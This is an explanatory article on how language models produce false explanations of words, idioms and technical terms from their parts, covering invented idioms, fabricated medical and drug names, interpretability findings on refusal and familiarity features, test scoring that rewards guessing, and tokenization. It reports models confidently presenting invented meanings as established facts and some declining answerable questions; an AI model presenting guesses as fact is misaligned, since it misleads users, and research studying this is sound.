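# Folk etymology in language models: wrong explanations of words, idioms and technical terms from their parts

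## How the parts of a word can mislead

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can produce a gloss (a short explanation of what an expression means) by drawing on what their training text contained about the whole expression, or by joining the meanings of its constituents, the meaningful parts such as the two words of a compound. Joining the parts often works, but when it fails it produces a false decomposition, a gloss that wrongly derives an expression's meaning or origin from its parts. People make similar mistakes about where words come from, which linguists call folk etymology. Few researchers have studied these mistakes in language models under that name, so much of the evidence comes from related work on idioms, new words, made-up words and models' explanations of their own answers.

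D. L. Shell published Shell sort, a method for putting a list in order, in 1959, and the textbook chapter *Shellsort* gives his surname as the source of the name. A reader who doesn't know this might take "shell" to mean an outer layer and guess that the method works layer by layer, perhaps from the outside in. A programmer might think instead of the shell of an operating system, the program that accepts typed commands.

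Shell sort builds on insertion sort, which takes the items one at a time and moves each back past its larger neighbours until it is in place. Insertion sort is fast on a list that is nearly in order but slow on a jumbled one, so Shell sort first moves items over long distances to put the list roughly in order. It picks a gap, sorts each set of items that lie that far apart, and repeats with a smaller gap. The last gap is always one, which makes the final pass a plain insertion sort. With the list 7 3 8 5 2 6 1 4 and a gap of four, Shell sort compares 7 with 2, 3 with 6, 8 with 1 and 5 with 4, which leaves 2 3 1 4 7 6 8 5. A gap of two then gives 1 3 2 4 7 5 8 6, and the final pass puts the list in order. Shell sort needs nine swaps in total, including four in the last pass, while insertion sort alone would have needed nineteen swaps of neighbours.

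Shellsort has no layers, since the small lists it sorts interleave across the whole length of the big one. But its passes use a shrinking gap, which looks a little like peeling, so a determined writer could still read shells into it. This false explanation of the name is hard to catch because it can accompany an accurate description of the procedure.

Even a reader who recognizes the surnames in a term can get its history wrong. *Shell sort* (Black and Kagel, 2007), an entry in an algorithms dictionary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the variant name "Shell-Metzner sort" to a 1976 magazine article. Marlene Metzner had only coded the method in Fortran for a user group's newsletter, with full credit to Shell, and she wrote in 2003 that she "had nothing to do with the sort". The name wrongly suggests that she and Shell invented it together.

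### Compositional meaning and transparency

Working out a meaning from the parts usually works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) describes the principle that the meaning of a phrase or sentence is determined by its structure and the meanings of its parts. Defenders of the principle argue that it best explains how people understand phrases they have never met. Anyone who knows the words and the rules for combining them can understand "Book thieves steal" without a dictionary entry for "book thieves".

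The principle leaves open what counts as a part. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality* points out that a frozen phrase such as "a lot of" can be treated as a single unit. So Shell sort is not a serious problem for compositionality. Once "Shell" is taken as a surname, "the sort associated with Shell" is a good reading. The mistake in the layered gloss comes earlier, in treating "Shell" as the common noun.

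*Conceptualizing semantic transparency* (Auch, Gagné and Spalding, 2020) defines transparency as how well someone can determine a word's meaning from its parts. An expression is transparent if its parts reveal its meaning and opaque if they do not, and most expressions fall somewhere between.

"Snowman" is fairly transparent, but its parts don't show how they are related. A snowman is made of snow, while a milkman delivers milk. "Kick the bucket" is at the other extreme, since neither kicking nor buckets suggest dying. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang et al., 2025) describes idioms as non-compositional because their figurative meaning often diverges strongly from the literal one. "Shell sort" is in between. "Sort" has its ordinary computing meaning but "Shell" is only a name, so a reader who correctly interprets "sort" may assume that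 "Shell" can be interpreted the same way.

The scale is rough, because researchers have measured transparency in several ways and, as Auch and colleagues note, have sometimes reached conflicting results. Transparency also depends on the reader. A German speaker easily sees that "hamburger" is derived from "Hamburg", but the word is puzzling to an English speaker who has never connected the sandwich with a city.

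### Two senses of folk etymology

Folk etymology can mean a popular but false belief about a word's origin, or a change in the word that such a belief causes. Castaño (2014), in *Folk etymology*, uses the second sense, in which speakers assume a link between an unfamiliar word and a familiar one and then alter the unfamiliar word's form or meaning to fit.

Hamburger is the standard example. Merriam-Webster's *Hamburger* derives the word from German *Hamburger*, "of Hamburg", and dates its first known English use to 1884. The German word consists of *Hamburg* and the ending *-er*, but English speakers recognised "ham" at the front and split the word into "ham" and "burger". They then used "burger" to form "cheeseburger" and "fishburger". It is now correct to split "cheeseburger" into "cheese" and "burger", although the same split of "hamburger" is still historically wrong.

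"Bridegroom" changed in a similar way. The Old English word was *brydguma*, from words for "bride" and "man". By the sixteenth century the more familiar "groom" had replaced the second part.

The term "algorithm" comes from the name of the ninth-century mathematician al-Khwārizmī, through an older form, "algorism". By the Renaissance its origin was in doubt, and Knuth, in *The Art of Computer Programming*, reports that early linguists tried to derive it from combinations such as *algiros* ("painful") and *arithmos* ("number"). Others credited a King Algor of Castile. Erickson (2016), in *Introduction*, adds medieval tales of a Greek philosopher or an Indian king with a similar name, and says their tellers may have meant them only as memory aids.

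These false beliefs about origin do not by themselves change the word. But a mistaken connection with *arithmos* did change its spelling from *s* to *th*, according to Trudgill in *Who knew algorithms had been around so long*. The people responsible were educated, so the term "folk" is a poor guide to who makes such errors.

Castaño writes that a change of this kind succeeds only if many speakers come to believe the assumed origin. A single wrong explanation from a language model therefore resembles folk etymology in the sense of a false belief about a word. It would lead to folk etymology in the sense of a change in the word only if people accepted the explanation and began to spell, pronounce or use the word differently.

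### What a model does with a request for a definition

A language model works on tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes such a model as a mathematical model of the statistical distribution of tokens in a vast body of human writing. Given the question "What does Shell sort mean?", the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Some chatbots can also search the web, but the basic loop has no separate step for checking a dictionary or confirming that the term exists.

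A model can therefore produce a fluent definition by retrieval, using what it has stored about the whole expression, or by composition, building the meaning from the parts. The wording may not show which process it used, and knowing how the model was trained doesn't settle the question either. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) warns against treating one feature of these systems, such as next-token training, as a full account of what they are. Determining how a model produced a particular definition requires experiments.

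Models cannot always retrieve a word's meaning. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026), a test built on recent Korean coinages, asked models to define each word with no context. Thirteen proprietary models gave a fully correct definition for 34.7% of words that predated their training cutoff and for 11.1% of later ones. A single sentence showing the word in use added about 20 percentage points. The scoring counted a refusal to answer as an error, so the figures show how often models lacked the meaning but not how often they composed a false one.

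### Four cases

The most obvious failure is a wrong meaning derived from the parts, such as "Shell sort arranges a list in nested layers". *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) found a similar error with terms that a document defines in its own way. When that definition was removed, the two models in one test used a common word's usual meaning on about 98% of items. Common words with a new definition also caused more errors than invented words did. The study tested whole words, so it is only indirect evidence about meanings derived from parts, but in both cases a familiar form seems to suggest a meaning, and nothing in the answer shows that information is missing.

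Asking again may not help much. In the same study, a majority vote left 65% of the initial errors on redefined common words uncorrected. On the synthetic questions given to both models, DeepSeek V4 Flash made 78% of the errors that OpenAI's GPT-6-astra had made, so agreement between models is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

A model used as a judge may also miss errors in jargon. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) concludes that models can tell when a term appears in the wrong context, but cannot reliably judge a definition when the context is right. "Sorting in layers" is at least about sorting, so a model would probably not catch that error.

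A model may also define an expression that does not exist. Suppose someone makes up the term "lantern sort" and asks what it means. The name sounds plausible because pancake sort and bead sort are real algorithms. The model could answer that a marker lights up each item in turn. That might be a sensible guess based on the words, but it is an error if the model presents it as established usage.

Some tasks require guessing what a word means from its form. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 created words for an artificial language, with sounds meant to suggest their meanings, and both people and a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could guess those meanings. This shows that models can extract meaning from unfamiliar forms, but not that they mistake invented words for real ones.

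A model can define a word correctly and still fail at formation analysis, which means saying how speakers made the word and from what. "A hamburger is a patty of minced beef in a bun; the first ones contained ham" defines the food correctly but gets the word's history wrong. Kim and colleagues asked models to choose a word's formation type from six options. For words older than the training cutoff, adding the correct definition raised the proprietary models' average accuracy only from 53.9% to 57.2%.

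*DualCoTs* (2024) gives an example from Chinese, though the error concerns an idiom's literary source, not its parts. ChatGPT correctly explained 如花似玉, "as pretty as flower and jade", but attributed it to a volume of the *Records of the Grand Historian*. The idiom comes from a poem in the Airs of Wei.

In the remaining case, the model gives a correct answer but a wrong account of how it reached it. For example, a model might describe Shell sort correctly and add that it worked out the meaning from the surname Shell. The model could not have worked out the procedure from the surname, and the description more likely came from stored text about the method as a whole.

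### Correct, plausible and faithful

An explanation is correct if it fits the facts about the expression, plausible if people find it believable, and faithful if it correctly reports what made the model give its answer. *LExT* (2025) makes much the same distinction between plausible and faithful explanations.

In explanations of words, "because" can introduce two different claims that are easy to confuse. "It has that name because Shell invented it" is about events in 1959 and can be checked in a library. "I gave that definition because I recognised the name" is about the computation that produced the definition. If a model really did combine "shell" and "sort" into a story about layers, and then reported doing so, it would be giving a faithful explanation of a wrong answer. Whether an etymology is true therefore does not, by itself, show whether the model's account of how it reached its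 answer is faithful.

Plausibility is the easiest of the three to achieve. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train models makes the models' explanations of themselves plausible by default. Faithfulness is much harder to establish because nobody can read a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that the conclusions from these tests can vary across tasks and models.

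The word "faithfulness" adds some confusion because its meaning varies between papers. In research on hallucination, the production of false or unsupported text, it often means that an output agrees with the user's input or with itself, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out. *DualCoTs* uses "unfaithfully" even more loosely, for factually wrong text. ChatGPT's misplaced idiom is unfaithful in that loose sense, but the wrong book title doesn't show whether the model also misreported its own reasoning.

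## Why models explain expressions that do not exist

A language model asked to define "lantern sort" can reply that no such method exists. But it has no built-in check that a term exists, so it may start on a definition instead. An invented expression, meaning a phrase or term made up for a test, has no established meaning for the model to retrieve. If the model answers anyway, the most readily available source for a definition is the expression's parts, here "lantern" and "sort".

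### The badger saying

In April 2025 people noticed that they could type any made-up saying into Google Search, add the word "meaning", and get an explanation from AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of the results. The best-known example was "You can't lick a badger twice". Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reported that the summary interpreted this as meaning you can't deceive someone again after they have fallen for a trick once.

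That reading is coherent, perhaps because the expression resembles "Fool me once, shame on you". The expressions Engadget invented were harder to explain. For "You can't golf without a fish", AI Overviews interpreted the fish as the golf ball, which "might be seen as a 'fish' due to its shape".

The programmer Simon Willison tried "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" on Google, which explained it noun by noun. The swan stood for something small and harmless and the hurricane for something overwhelming, so the saying meant that some events are beyond anyone's control. Google linked to two pages, one about Hurricane Milton as a possible "black swan event" and one about coping with black swans. The search had apparently found pages that shared words with the phrase but none that contained it.

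In a reply printed on 24 April in Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025), Google said that when people make nonsensical or "false premise" searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the little web content available. It called such gaps "data voids" and said it had rolled out improvements to keep AI Overviews from appearing for them. But when Android Authority tried phrases of its own, AI Overviews explained them even though the same results page showed no matches for the exact wording, which was evidence that nobody used them.

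Google gave no figures for how much its fix helped. The nearest evidence on later models comes from BullshitBench, a set of nonsensical questions that sound plausible. Arena, a site that compares models, reports that the share of questions a model clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, scored highest. Before the third quarter of 2025, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor had accepted nonsense at least half the time. So developers can largely train models not to accept nonsense, though many had not. A model that rejects these questions could still accept a sensible question about a term that does not exist, which the benchmark does not test.

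### Is a reading of a new phrase a mistake?

Kyle Orland of Ars Technica partly defended AI Overviews in *Google Search's made-up AI explanations for sayings no one ever said, explained* (2025). A person who hears an unfamiliar proverb also assumes that it means something and looks for a likely reading. On this view, the explanation of the badger saying was a reasonable interpretation, and the error was to present it as the meaning of an established saying.

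This seems right. A good answer would have been "I can't find this saying, but it might mean that you can't fool someone twice", which gives the same interpretation without the false claim that the saying is in use.

Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, had already defended absurd AI answers on different grounds. People who provoke them want something funny to share rather than information, so a silly answer is the correct one for their purpose. Most of the people who typed the badger phrase had this purpose, since they knew it was made up.

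The defence is much weaker for technical terms. Sarkar grants that an answer can mislead people with a genuine question when its absurdity is less obvious. A student who finds "lantern sort" in a classmate's notes wants to know what the term means, and a fluent paragraph about markers that light up each item would look like a correct answer.

### Invented medical terms

Much of the evidence comes from medicine, because a confident account of a disease that does not exist could hurt someone. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases and had physicians check them. Each case contained one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. The researchers gave the cases to six models and counted an error whenever a model elaborated on the false detail.

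The models did so in 50% to 82% of cases. Adding a warning to use only clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty lowered the average across all six models from 66% to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick its most probable token, brought no significant improvement. This suggests that the models produced the false details because they were probable continuations, not because of unlucky sampling.

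In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, one of the senior researchers said the warning cut errors "nearly in half", though the average error rate fell by a third. The reduction shows that the models could often have avoided these errors but did not do so by default. The warning would be less attractive in a clinic if it also made the models doubt real tests and diseases.

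Some of the invented terms had parts that suggested a meaning. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* (2025) lists a blood test for "serum neurostatin", where "neuro-" suggests nerves, and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign", which suggests a twisting shape in or near the heart. Other terms looked like surnames. One chatbot described "Casper-Lew Syndrome" as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches, and another answer described "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder of the gut.

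The name "Casper-Lew" has no meaningful parts that could suggest a stiff neck. The word "syndrome" makes a list of symptoms likely, and the rest of the case might suggest which ones. So models can invent a definition even when a term cannot be broken into meaningful parts. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found something similar, according to the summary in *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Models mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs, and the lists were apparently enough to cause the mistake.

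The headline rates from Omar and colleagues combine both sorts of term, so we can't tell from them whether meaningful parts make acceptance more likely. Mo and colleagues designed an experiment to test this. Drug names often end in a standard element that marks a class of medicine, such as "-cillin" for a family of antibiotics. For each of about 650 such elements, the researchers took a real drug (ampicillin), put its ending on an invented stem (dimicillin), and then put an invented ending on the same stem (dimiglimto). Of the two invented names, only dimicillin contains a part with a medical meaning.

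Mo and colleagues tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, on two tasks. In one, the models chose among four answers to "What is dimicillin?", one of which was "non-existent drug". In the other, they answered a question about whether the drug was effective for some condition. The models gave more answers that fitted the drug class, and more that treated the drug as real, for names like dimicillin than for names like dimiglimto. This is direct evidence that a familiar word part makes a model more likely to explain a word that does not exist.

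On the multiple-choice task, the effect was stronger in the larger models. This makes sense, because the ending "-cillin" can mislead a model only if it has learned what the ending means. On the open questions, two models with extra medical training were the most likely to accept invented drugs, and often treated even names like "dimiglimto" as real medicines. Models also accepted everyday words with drug endings, treating "tablecillin" as a plausible drug.

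The answers do not always fit a simple division between retrieving a meaning and composing one. Mo and colleagues checked 70 responses that had accepted a fictitious drug and found that about 79% contained claims they could trace to real drugs. Often the model had treated the invented name as another name for an existing medicine and transferred that medicine's properties. In these cases, part of the invented name led the model to stored facts about a similar word, which it then applied to the invented one.

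If Orland is right that a labelled guess would be acceptable, the tone of a model's answer matters as much as its content. Gemini 3 Flash expressed doubt in 1.8% of the answers in which it accepted a fictitious drug, and the small open model OLMo 3 did so in 27%. Asking models to reason before answering made them more cautious about fictitious drugs, but also slightly more likely to reject real ones.

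### Invented idioms and names

Idioms make the problem harder because real ones also look odd when read literally, so oddness doesn't show that a phrase is fake. Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *FFE-HALLU*, tested this in Persian with 200 fabricated idioms and proverbs. They made some by altering real expressions. For example, they changed "The moon won't stay behind the clouds" to "The sun won't stay behind the clouds", and reversed "A wise enemy is better than a foolish friend" to favor the foolish friend. GPT-4o drafted others that borrowed only the rhythm of proverbs or their typical references to customs and historical figures, and native speakers checked that nobody used them.

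The researchers asked six models whether each expression was fake and, separately, whether it was real. On average across the two questions, GPT-4.1 wrongly accepted 14.5% of the fake expressions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 61.75% and Gemma 3 27B 83.25%. Models did worst on inverted meanings and on imitations of proverb structure, and did better when one word was out of place.

The wording of the question had a large effect. DeepSeek-V3 erred on 63% of the expressions with one question and on 3.5% with the other, and its two answers were consistent for only 38.5% of them. So for about 60% of the expressions, the model gave the same one-word reply to "Is it fake?" and "Is it real?", which cannot both be right. (The paper's main text links the high error rate to the "fake" question and its appendix links it to the "real" question, but the replies are contradictory either way.) These answers don't seem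 to reflect a settled judgement about whether the phrase exists.

The detection test also contained only fabrications. A model that called every expression fake would have scored perfectly, so a low acceptance rate does not show that a model knows Persian idioms. For example, Qwen3-235B accepted only about a fifth of the fake idioms, but when the researchers gave it a meaning and asked for a real idiom that matched it, it invented a phrase or answered literally about 69% of the time.

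Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to names in *HalluLens*. They mixed the words of existing species and medicine names to make 8,000 new ones, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". They also had language models invent businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. Then they asked 13 models to describe these things. In a separate test they asked factual questions whose answers were in Wikipedia, so they could measure both how often a model accepts a false name and how often it declines a question it could have answered. The table gives percentages for five of the models, all from 2024.

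| Model | Declined answerable questions | Answered correctly | Accepted recombined names | Accepted other invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 19.0 | 60.5 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 52.6 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.1 | 24.2 | 90.9 | 76.1 |

All 13 models accepted the recombined names more often than the others. The real words inside them may not be the reason, since "Storyhouse" contains real words too. The names also differ in subject matter. Many plants and beetles are obscure, so an unfamiliar species is more plausible than an unfamiliar event.

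A model can describe something that does not exist by drawing on the parts of its name. Asked about the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei", Claude replied that it was a flowering plant in the genus *Koponeniella*, native to Mexico, and that it could say nothing more with confidence. The genus comes from the first word. The country may well have come from the second, since real plants called *brandegeei* commonly honour the Brandegees, botanists who collected in Mexico.

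*PhantomBench* (2026) comes closest to testing invented technical terms. It combines words, or fragments of words, from existing terms, then discards any combination that already occurs in a web-scale body of text, since one that sounds new may well be in use somewhere. The same method could produce a hundred terms like "lantern sort".

### Phrases that exist only in text

A filter of that sort relies on terms in use referring to something real, but "vegetative electron microscopy" appears in scientific papers although no such technique exists. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two 1950s articles in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The digitising software read across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the other. Decades later the phrase turned up in papers by Iranian researchers. The likely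 cause was translation, since the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique.

Snoswell and colleagues then gave language models passages from the original articles to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The phrase was in a sense known to these models, because they had learned it from text.

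The parts of the phrase could even suggest a plausible meaning. In bacteriology, a vegetative cell is a growing cell, not a dormant spore, so "electron microscopy of growing cells" sounds like something a laboratory might do. However, the experiment tested how models continued a passage, not how they would define the phrase if asked.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a disease called bixonimania in early 2024 and described it as irritation and darkening of the eyelids from the blue light of screens, ThePrint reports. She wanted to see whether language models would absorb the fabrication. Popular chatbots went on to tell people with sore eyes that they might have it, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

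The ending "-mania" normally marks a mental disorder, and a model working from the name would have had little reason to mention eyelids. The chatbots' answers matched the description that Thunström had planted, so the chatbots probably got it from training text or a web search. A model can therefore give a false definition of a nonexistent term without deriving it from the term's parts. To tell how the model arrived at its definition, a researcher has to know what it could have read.

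### A familiarity signal that switches off refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated why Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, declines to answer in some cases and answers in others. They broke the model's internal activity down into features, patterns that each tend to go with one recognisable idea, and traced how some features strengthen or weaken others.

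Researchers found features for declining to answer that are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. A question about Michael Jordan activates other features, which respond to familiar people and things. These suppress the features for declining, and the model answers that Jordan played basketball. The invented name "Michael Batkin" does little to activate the features for familiar entities, so the features for declining stay active and the model replies that it doesn't know who he is. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar entities, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

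This mechanism can fail without anyone interfering with it. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a well-known paper that he had not written. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that recognising his name was enough to suppress the model's refusal, even though it had no suitable paper to retrieve.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, reported a similar result in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some features responded to films, songs, cities and athletes that the model could recall facts about, and others responded to ones it could not. Strengthening the feature for unknown entities made the model refuse more often, while strengthening the feature for known entities made it invent facts about entities it could not recall. These effects show that the features influence whether the model answers.

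This could produce a definition of "lantern sort". Both words are common, and "sort" after another noun is a familiar pattern in computing. If the two words activate the familiarity signal strongly enough, the model doesn't refuse and has to continue with some definition. It has none for the whole term, so the most likely words are ones that fit "lantern" and "sort".

But compounds may need different treatment from people's names. Nobody can work out who Michael Batkin is from "Michael" and "Batkin", so a model should decline to answer. The meaning of "bicycle cupboard", however, is clear from its parts, even though no dictionary lists it. A model that declined to explain every unfamiliar phrase would fail on ordinary ones like this. It has to judge whether a phrase is a new one whose parts explain it or is meant as an established term, and it often can't tell from the words alone.

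Neither group tested invented compounds. The nearest causal evidence comes from Mo and colleagues, who ran their drug names through two models of about seven billion parameters. They gave the model an invented name such as dimiglimto, replaced its internal activity at one point with activity copied from a run on dimicillin, and measured how much the answer changed. Copying activity from the end of the drug's name had a strong effect in the early-to-middle layers, roughly the second to the tenth. In later layers, the effect shifted to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

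So information from the ending enters the model's representation of the drug early and later pushes the model towards treating the drug as real. That fits the idea that familiar parts make an unfamiliar whole seem familiar. However, Mo and colleagues did not look for features that signal a known entity or trigger a refusal. The ending might suppress a refusal, or it might make a particular definition so probable that the model gives it instead of refusing. The experiment can't distinguish between these mechanisms.

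### Tests that reward a guess

The internal account does not explain why training sets the balance where it does. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that some errors are unavoidable when a model first learns from text, because producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling them from invalid ones. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but they think it often doesn't, because developers aim for high scores on tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

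The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn nothing. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p*, which beats zero however small *p* is. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess becomes

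*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 40% sure would lose 1.4 points on average by guessing.

Vocabulary tests are usually also biased toward guessing. If every item is a real word, "there is no such term" is never the right answer, and composing a meaning from the parts will sometimes earn a point. Training a model to do well on *KoAGE*, which uses real coinages and penalizes refusals, would teach it to guess.

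Kalai and colleagues support their argument with theory and a review of how popular tests award points. They did not run the direct experiment, which would be to train models under different scoring rules and then ask them about invented compounds. The results from Bang and colleagues show the conflict that Kalai and colleagues describe. GPT-4o gave by far the most correct answers of the models in the table and would rank first if only correct answers counted, but it accepted about two thirds of the recombined names. Llama 3.1 405B accepted about one in nine, but it declined more than half of the questions it should have answered.

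The same table suggests that scoring can't be the whole explanation. Claude 3 Sonnet declined answerable questions almost exactly as often as Llama 3.1 405B did but accepted five times as many recombined names, so it was much worse at choosing when to decline.

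## Whether tokenization causes wrong decompositions

A model that composes a definition has to build it from tokens, the pieces that a tokenizer cuts text into before the model processes it. Tokenizers often split words where a linguist would not. The tokenizer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, split the rare word "superbizarre" so that "superb" was one of the pieces. A model that treated the pieces as the word's meaningful parts would wrongly include "superb" in the meaning of a word that means "extremely strange".

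The tokenization hypothesis is that cuts like this cause false decompositions. If it is right, wrong glosses should follow the token boundaries, so a model should mistake "superbizarre" for something good rather than something small. Cutting the same word differently should also change the gloss. And the errors should disappear when every word in an expression is a single token, because there is no bad cut to cause them.

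### How byte-pair encoding cuts words

Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a series of merges. The tokenizer starts with single bytes, which for English text are single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a body of text, joins the pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough.

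If a short text contains "the" ten times, "then" five times, "hot" four times and "head" three times, "h" and "e" are adjacent 18 times, more often than any other pair, so the tokenizer merges them first. The table shows all seven merges. When pairs tie, the tokenizer merges the one that comes first in the word.

| Merge | Pair joined | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 18 | t·he, t·he·n, h·o·t, he·a·d |
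| 2 | t + he | 15 | the, the·n, h·o·t, he·a·d |
| 3 | the + n | 5 | the, then, h·o·t, he·a·d |
| 4 | h + o | 4 | the, then, ho·t, he·a·d |
| 5 | ho + t | 4 | the, then, hot, he·a·d |
| 6 | he + a | 3 | the, then, hot, hea·d |
| 7 | hea + d | 3 | the, then, hot, head |

To tokenize a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. Given "hothead", it first joins "h" and "e", then adds the "t" before them, which leaves h·o·the·a·d. Merge 4 turns this into ho·the·a·d, and no other merge applies. The vocabulary contains "hot" and "head", but neither appears in the result. The token "the" crosses the boundary between them because the tokenizer learned it before either word, as its letters occur together more often.

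Real tokenizers also split words at points that don't match their meaningful parts. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, receives "northeastern" as n·ort·he·astern, where "he" straddles the boundary between "north" and "eastern". Some splits suggest a false derivation, such as cler·king for "clerking" and steps·tones for "stepstones", both listed in *Evaluating Subword Tokenization* (Batsuren, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024).

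### The "superbizarre" experiment

Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021), in *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, argued that bad splits should matter only for words whose meanings the model hasn't stored. BERT's tokenizer splits "mobilize" into mob·ili·ze, but the word occurs 6,904 times in the English Wikipedia, BERT's main training text, so BERT could have stored its meaning. "Templatize" never occurs there, so BERT has to compose its meaning from te·mp·lat·ize, and those pieces are little help.

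To test this, they trained two versions of BERT with the same vocabulary. One version split words in the standard way, and the other split them into stems and affixes (prefixes and suffixes), such as "super" and "bizarre". Each version classified single words without context. The researchers took more than 420,000 words and their labels from Amazon reviews, scientific articles and Reddit posts. A word that appeared mostly in one- and two-star reviews, for example, counted as negative.

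The table gives F1 scores out of 100. F1 falls when a classifier misses members of a class or wrongly adds others to it.

| Classification | Standard cuts | Stem-and-affix cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative (Amazon) | 62.4 | 63.9 |
| Physics or computer science (articles) | 70.0 | 72.3 |
| Entertainment or discussion (Reddit) | 66.4 | 70.1 |

The gains are modest, but people scored only 71% to 78% on samples of the same words, so there was little room for improvement. As Hofmann and colleagues expected, the gains appeared among rare and fairly rare words. On words that occurred more than 500 times, the standard cuts did as well or better.

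Individual words show larger effects. When the standard tokenizer split "overseasoned" into overseas·oned, BERT gave the correct label, negative, an average probability of 22%. With "over" and "seasoned" as separate pieces, the probability was 96%. For "promosque", which the tokenizer split into promo·sque, the probability of the correct label rose from 7% to 96%.

This is the closest anyone has come to showing that errors follow token boundaries, but Hofmann and colleagues chose these words because the two versions differed most on them. A label is also weak evidence of how BERT interpreted a word. BERT may have connected "overseasoned" with foreign countries, or it may just have failed to recognize "season" in it.

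The stem-and-affix version also put a hyphen after each prefix and restored letters that words had lost, so "applausive" became "applause" plus "ive". Part of the improvement may come from the repaired spelling rather than from where the words were cut.

### Alien subwords

Batsuren and colleagues call a cut "alien" if at least two of its pieces have no meaningful connection to the word, as in j·ogging. They contrast it with a cut along morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of a word. Their experiment is closer to glossing because the models had to decide whether a definition matched a word. The wrong definitions belonged to similar-looking words, such as "snowline" paired with the definition of "handline", a kind of fishing line.

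| Model | Single token | Cut along morphemes | Alien cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 93.3% | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| BERT | 95.3% | 77.0% | 72.4% |
| RoBERTa | 95.6% | 72.4% | 66.8% |
| DeBERTa | 95.9% | 75.5% | 68.4% |

In every model, accuracy was four to seven points lower for words with alien cuts. Words kept as single tokens scored at least 18 points higher than the rest, but this gap should not all be credited to tokenization, because the columns contain different words. Tokenizers keep common words whole, and models have had more chances to learn what those words mean. Hofmann and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting the same words in two ways.

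The ranking was different on a second task, in which the models judged whether two words were related in meaning. They averaged 89.6% on word pairs split at morpheme boundaries and 75.4% on pairs of single-token words, so keeping a word whole does not always help.

One example suggests that models can confuse words with the same alien piece. RoBERTa correctly classified "A woman in orange sunglasses jogs" as implying "A person is jogging". When the researchers changed the verbs to "embogs" and "shogging", it still classified the first sentence as implying the second, though its confidence fell from 99% to 84%.

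### How models put words back together

These models are small and old by current standards, but even they handled most badly split words. A bad split doesn't determine the meaning a model gives a word, since models rarely misinterpret ordinary words like "northeastern". Their early layers largely reassemble the pieces.

A model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms each list. The list for a word's last token can therefore include information from the word's earlier tokens and come to represent the whole word.

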